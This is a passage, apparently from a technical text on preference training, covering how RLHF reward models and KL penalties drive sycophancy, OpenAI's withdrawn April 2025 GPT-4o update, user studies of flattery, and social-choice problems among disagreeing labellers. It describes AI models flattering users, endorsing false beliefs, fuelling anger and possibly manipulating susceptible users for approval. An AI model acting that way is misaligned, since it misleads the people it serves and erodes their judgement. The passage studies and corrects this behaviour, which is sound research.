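Agreement rises exactly when the covariance, taken over the reference model's responses, is positive, which means that agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/β) than correcting ones.

Suppose a user believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model has only two possible replies. The reference model agrees with probability 0.3 and corrects the user with probability 0.7. Labellers choose agreement 62% of the time, so the reward model gives it 1.5 and the correction 1.0. At a beta of 1, the exponentials of these rewards are 4.48 and 2.72, and Z is 0.3 × 4.48 + 0.7 × 2.72 = 3.25. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (4.48 − 2.72) = 0.37. Dividing it by Z gives 0.11, so the probability of agreeing rises from 30% to 41%.

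| Beta | Chance of agreeing if it starts at 30% | Chance of agreeing if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

With a weak penalty, a preference held by 62% of labellers produces a model that agrees almost every time. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears if the reference model is already confident of the truth, but the last column shows that this protection also depends on beta.

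Comparing average rewards can lead to the wrong prediction about whether training will make agreement more or less common. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 4. Agreement has a lower average reward, 0.4. At β = 4, training reduces the rate of agreement from 30% to 28%. At β = 1, the few charming responses dominate the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses, and the rate rises from 30% to 50%.

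In this theory, only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can tilt the reward towards either side. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of labellers choosing them in these comparisons is positive. Being chosen most of the time isn't enough. If labellers choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, its average log-odds are −0.09, and the reward slightly favours corrections.

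To see how often public reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and had the user either state a mistaken belief or object to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

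They then used best-of-n selection to test whether this bias predicts behaviour. Picking from more responses made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. The overall effect of training therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found both increases and decreases in sycophancy.

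Who does the labelling may matter too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they are more likely to share a mistaken belief in the prompt.

### A penalty on agreement

The same analysis leads to a correction. On prompts that contain a false belief, subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response, where

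λ = β × ln( average exp(r/β) when agreeing / average exp(r/β) when correcting )

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the Great Wall example, λ is 0.5 at any beta, which exactly cancels the difference in reward and keeps the chance of agreeing at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. The penalty does not reduce the sycophancy already present in the reference model.

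To use the penalty, developers must know which prompts contain false beliefs, because penalising all agreement would discourage the model from confirming true ones. They also need a program that detects agreement, even when it is only implied, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. A single penalty for all prompts would be more practical than calculating one for each. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with either version. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection. Whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF remains untested.

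### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was published on 2 May and adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

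The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects.

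A small change in weighting can reverse which reply training rewards. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above a flattering reply, while user ratings put the flattering reply 2 points ahead. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the correction leads by 0.4, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the flattering reply leads by 0.2.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could not have ruled out sycophancy, since it measured the same kind of approval that the new reward signal was meant to increase.

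OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user ratings carries a more serious risk, because it gives a model an incentive to manipulate the most susceptible users.

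### Why users reward flattery

Users may not recognise flattery as a fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on questions about personal behaviour (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. In one case described by The Decoder, a technology news site, a visitor to a park without bins had hung rubbish on a tree. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the visitor's intention to clean up.

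Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model set up to be either supportive or critical. Those who talked to the supportive model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

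Participants in all three experiments also rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live conversations, they trusted the supportive model more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them rate it lower but did not make it less persuasive. Many described the supportive model as "objective" or "fair".

A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to favour support over criticism. The experiments did not include a neutral reply, so they do not show whether people would prefer flattery to a tactful response that avoids taking sides. They also measured opinions and intentions straight after the exchange, before the harm from bad advice had appeared.

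### Tests that separate approval from correctness

Approval can rise without accuracy improving. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct both before and after training, and people always approve 70% of the correct ones. If they go from approving 40% of the wrong answers to approving 65%, overall approval rises from 55% to 67.5%. To detect this, developers need to use questions whose answers they know but the evaluators cannot see, and record accuracy and the approval of wrong answers separately, as Wen and colleagues did. Giving some evaluators more time, or tools to check facts, would show how many approvals are due to haste.

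To test for sycophancy, a developer can change only the user's stated view. The same question can be asked with no opinion, a correct opinion or a wrong one, and the developer can also object after the model answers. The test needs correct opinions because a model that always contradicted the user would pass if every opinion were wrong. Yao and colleagues also measure how firmly a model held its original answer, which helps to distinguish giving in to pressure from reconsidering a guess.

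Developers can test the reward model before they train a policy on it. Shapira and colleagues score pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, to show where training is likely to increase sycophancy. It is worth comparing the averages of exp(r/β) as well as the average scores, and using responses of similar length so that a preference for length does not distort the result.

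After correcting a bias, developers need to examine what the new policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two starting policies, through either best-of-n selection or full training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together with accuracy.

Personal advice has no answer key to check a model's responses against. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticise researchers for not studying how people perceive it. Cheng and colleagues used an online community's verdicts as their standard, and those verdicts reflect the community's norms. Researchers can also describe the same quarrel to the model in two separate conversations, once from each person's side. If the model tells both people that they were entirely in the right, it is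 agreeing with whoever is asking.

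## When labellers disagree

Labellers can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Some prefer blunt advice and others gentle advice, and people hold different political and religious views. A reward model and DPO's implicit reward both still give each response a single score, so training settles the disagreement even if the developer never chose a rule for doing so.

### How a compromise beats the majority's favourite

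Suppose 60% of labellers rank three possible responses to a prompt A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, a fitted Bradley-Terry model gives B a score of 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but only 40% of people prefer B to A. Most people prefer A to either alternative, but 40% rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

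Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score, the scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating another response. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. A hundred voters with the preferences above would give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40.

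According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and its critics say it rewards blandness. Some developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training. That amounts to a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many contests each response wins and would put A first.

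Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons go against including it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, though the Borda order is correct when differences between people act like the same random noise on every response. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme views decide.

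Under Borda's rule, labellers can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended to rank the responses A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite would come first.

### The choice of responses and labellers

If labellers never see C, they compare only A with B, and A comes first. In this example, B leads once C makes up more than a fifth of the responses that labellers see, even if no labeller changes their mind about A or B.

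A language model could easily push C over that threshold by writing many paraphrases of it. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, so adding a near-copy hardly changes the scores, though someone still has to decide which responses count as close.

Some dependence on the other options is hard to avoid. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking. He required a rule to respect unanimous preferences and to order any two options using only people's views of those two. With three or more options, only rules that copy one person's ranking meet both requirements. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that the usual solution is to let other options affect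 the result. They argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of such rules, to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

The mix of labellers also matters. *Inversion*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, warns that people who contribute more data have more influence, and suggests setting a minimum sample from each group. Setting a minimum makes data collection somewhat less efficient, since the most informative questions may be for people who are already well represented.

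### Preferences that go in circles

A group can have circular preferences even if each member's own ranking is consistent. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. No set of scores can represent this, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

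Three well-known voting rules give three different winners. Borda's rule gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A's win over B, and the remaining two majorities put B first. A reward model trained on all the pairs equally would match Borda's ranking and put C first, although a majority prefers B to C.

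It is unclear how often this happens with language models, because noise in individual votes could explain many of the circles that Zhu and colleagues found among designers.

### Why comparisons hide the groups

Suppose labellers fall into two opposed camps of equal size, one ranking three responses A, B, C and the other ranking them C, B, A. In a second population there are no such camps, and each of the six possible rankings is equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so if each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data is enough to distinguish them.

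Two answers from the same person can distinguish the two populations. In the first, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. In the second, only a third of them do. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per labeller can be enough to identify the types of labeller and how common each type is, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. Under different assumptions, Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying hidden types requires rankings of at least three responses. Both results depend on linking several judgements by one person, which can't be done if the dataset no longer records who made each judgement.

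### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement between people or criteria, not a lack of data, so it remains even with unlimited comparisons.

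They tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons, in which labellers had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which criterion applied to each pair. They then gave the model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The last two rows of the table use a version of the model that assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The cautious rule judges each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution.

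| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious rule | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only with the cautious rule. Together they nearly halved the rate found with a single score trained on both kinds of comparison, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a policy on them. The cautious rule also has a drawback when people disagree about taste, because it penalises any response that some love and others hate. A developer can use the spread to find where people disagree, but not to identify who holds which view.

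### Separate and personal models

A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each group of labellers, using demographic data or patterns in people's choices to form the groups. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use these models. The system can show a user more than one answer, write a statement that the groups could accept, pick the model that best fits the user, or choose a model at random each time. Splitting the labellers gives each model fewer comparisons to learn from, and people in the same demographic group may still disagree.

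Personalisation means fitting a model to one user's preferences. A single user is unlikely to make thousands of comparisons, so most methods learn a few common dimensions of preference from many people and then estimate where a new user falls on each.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that learns one user's taste without data from other people. UserAlign has a model generate a pool of 20 texts or 40 images and represents each as a list of numbers. It treats the user's taste as an unknown set of weights on those numbers. It then asks the user to choose between the response that looks best so far and the one that could beat it by most under any weights still possible. Each answer rules out the weights that contradict it, and the search stops when no other response could be much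 better.

This method is close to preferential Bayesian optimisation with an optimistic rule, but it is faster because it assumes every answer the user gives is correct. One careless click can therefore rule out what the user actually prefers. The user also has to make comparisons before getting a result, which may be acceptable when asking for a picture but not when asking a quick question.

Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. A model fitted to one person's approval could also learn to flatter that person.

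### Training as a game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the single score with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. This model can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Training then looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. Two players who both use this policy are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

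In their example, three groups of people are indifferent between most pairs of responses, but each group has one firm preference:

- the first always prefers B to A;
- the second always prefers A to C;
- the third always prefers C to B.

If the groups are the same size, each of these preferences wins two thirds of comparisons, and together they form a cycle. If the groups instead make up 32%, 34% and 34% of people, a reward model scores A slightly higher than the others, so RLHF without a KL penalty would produce only A. If the shares shift to 34%, 33% and 33%, it would produce only B. The Nash policy barely changes, going from 34% A, 34% B and 32% C to 33% A, 33% B and 34% C.

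The Nash policy does not always protect minorities. When one response wins a majority against each of the others, the unpenalised Nash policy produces only that response. In the opening example, that response is A, which 40% of people rank last, whereas RLHF would choose the compromise.

In training, the policy and an opponent each write a response, and the policy's reward is the predicted chance that its response wins, with a KL penalty. The most successful opponent was a blend of the current policy and the reference model. In comparisons of summaries judged by a large language model, the best Nash policy beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues say this does not show their method is better, because the two policies learned from different kinds of model and the researchers did not tune each method's settings thoroughly. Self-play can also be unstable, and *Proximal Point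 Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a way to stabilise it.

### How much satisfaction training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far the trained policy can fall short of the policy that would satisfy people most on average. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with their utilities multiplied by a sharpness s. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the trained policy's average utility.

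Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With s = 5, people split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair. Yet the first response has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can find the best response except by luck.

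With many possible responses, no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

For s = 5, the bound is about 2.5. Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, with or without a limit on KL divergence. Without that limit, RLHF's worst case is higher, but at most the square of the bound, or 6.4.

A limit on KL divergence can make RLHF far worse. Suppose s = 10 and 99.98% of people value X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the remaining 0.02% value Y at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between Z and either X or Y, and Z almost always wins. The few people who value Y give it slightly more wins against Z than X gets, so the reward model ranks Y above X. If the reference model rarely produces Z, the KL limit keeps Z rare, and training steers the policy towards Y, which has an average utility of 0.0002, instead of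 X, which has 0.1.

DPO has the same guarantees and failures as RLHF in this analysis. The example depends on labellers mostly judging responses that the reference model would not write, which gives developers another reason to collect comparisons of the model's own responses. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the worst case is when developers do this. Their results concern worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning satisfies people more in ordinary use.

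### Overruling a unanimous preference

Unlike Borda's rule, a reward model with limited flexibility can contradict a preference that everyone shares. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features.

A small version of their example has two features, detail and warmth. Sixty percent of labellers like both equally, and 40% want less detail and don't care about warmth. Response A has detail 2 and warmth 1, B has 1 and 1, and C has 0 and 0. D has 0.001 less detail than C and 0.0015 more warmth, so everyone prefers D to C. Fitting all six pairs gives weights of about 0.20 for detail and 0.11 for warmth, which put D slightly below C. The weights depend almost entirely on the other pairs, because their differences are much larger.

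The mistake does little harm here because C and D are similar. Halpern and colleagues also accept that unanimity is unlikely in practice, and treat respecting it as a minimum requirement that every standard voting rule meets. More flexible reward functions do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that it can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks.

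Ge and colleagues propose a rule that respects unanimous preferences and otherwise ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, as far as the features allow. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a trainable method with fewer violations than the Bradley-Terry model, but making it efficient for many responses is still an open problem. Hollender and Kraiczy instead change the data. They prove that ordinary training of a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity if, among other conditions, the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. Real responses are not spaced this evenly, and the resulting reward can still contradict consistent majorities.

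### One standard or many tastes

A developer may reply that they never aimed to average people's tastes. On questions with a correct answer, it is reasonable to treat disagreement as noise around the truth. If some labellers prefer a wrong date to the right one, nobody wants the model to give the wrong date in proportion to how many chose it. On questions of conduct too, a developer may want one public standard, such as always mentioning financial aid to students who might need it, regardless of what most users would choose.

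Constitutional AI follows this approach with its written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. Unanimity is much more likely among a handful of principles than among many people. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward that ranks it lower is plainly wrong.

A common standard moves the disagreement to an earlier stage without removing it. Principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict when someone asks for dangerous information, and the reward still has to trade them off. Conitzer and colleagues point out that somebody must also decide who writes the principles and how to combine different people's proposals. A common standard suits accuracy and safety better than style or humour, where one person's preference has no more authority than another's.

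### Loss of variety

Training can make a policy's responses more uniform than labellers' preferences are. Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and 60% of labellers prefer A while 40% prefer B. The table shows how often the best RLHF policy produces B.

| Beta | If the reference model writes B 50% of the time | If it writes B 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 40% | 3.4% |
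| 0.5 | 31% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.1% |

If the reference model writes A and B equally often, a policy trained with a beta of 1 matches the labellers' split. A lower beta weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model and nearly eliminates B, the minority's choice. A high beta keeps the policy close to the reference model, even where that differs from what the labellers prefer. If the reference model writes B only 5% of the time, no value of beta raises B to 40%, the share of labellers who prefer it.

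Variety can also shrink when labellers have no real disagreement, because a slight shared taste for the familiar can make a model very repetitive. Suppose a model knows ten equally good jokes and tells them equally often, and labellers pick the most familiar one over any other 55% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, the best policy tells that joke 45% of the time. At a beta of 0.02, this rises to more than 99.9%.

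Halpern and colleagues cite several studies linking preference training to less diverse responses, and say that stronger optimisation reduces diversity further. For example, lists became common in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Choosing at random among several policies would restore some variety, which Halpern and colleagues think especially useful in creative work. For controversial questions, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a few answers that together represent people's views and listing them in a single response.
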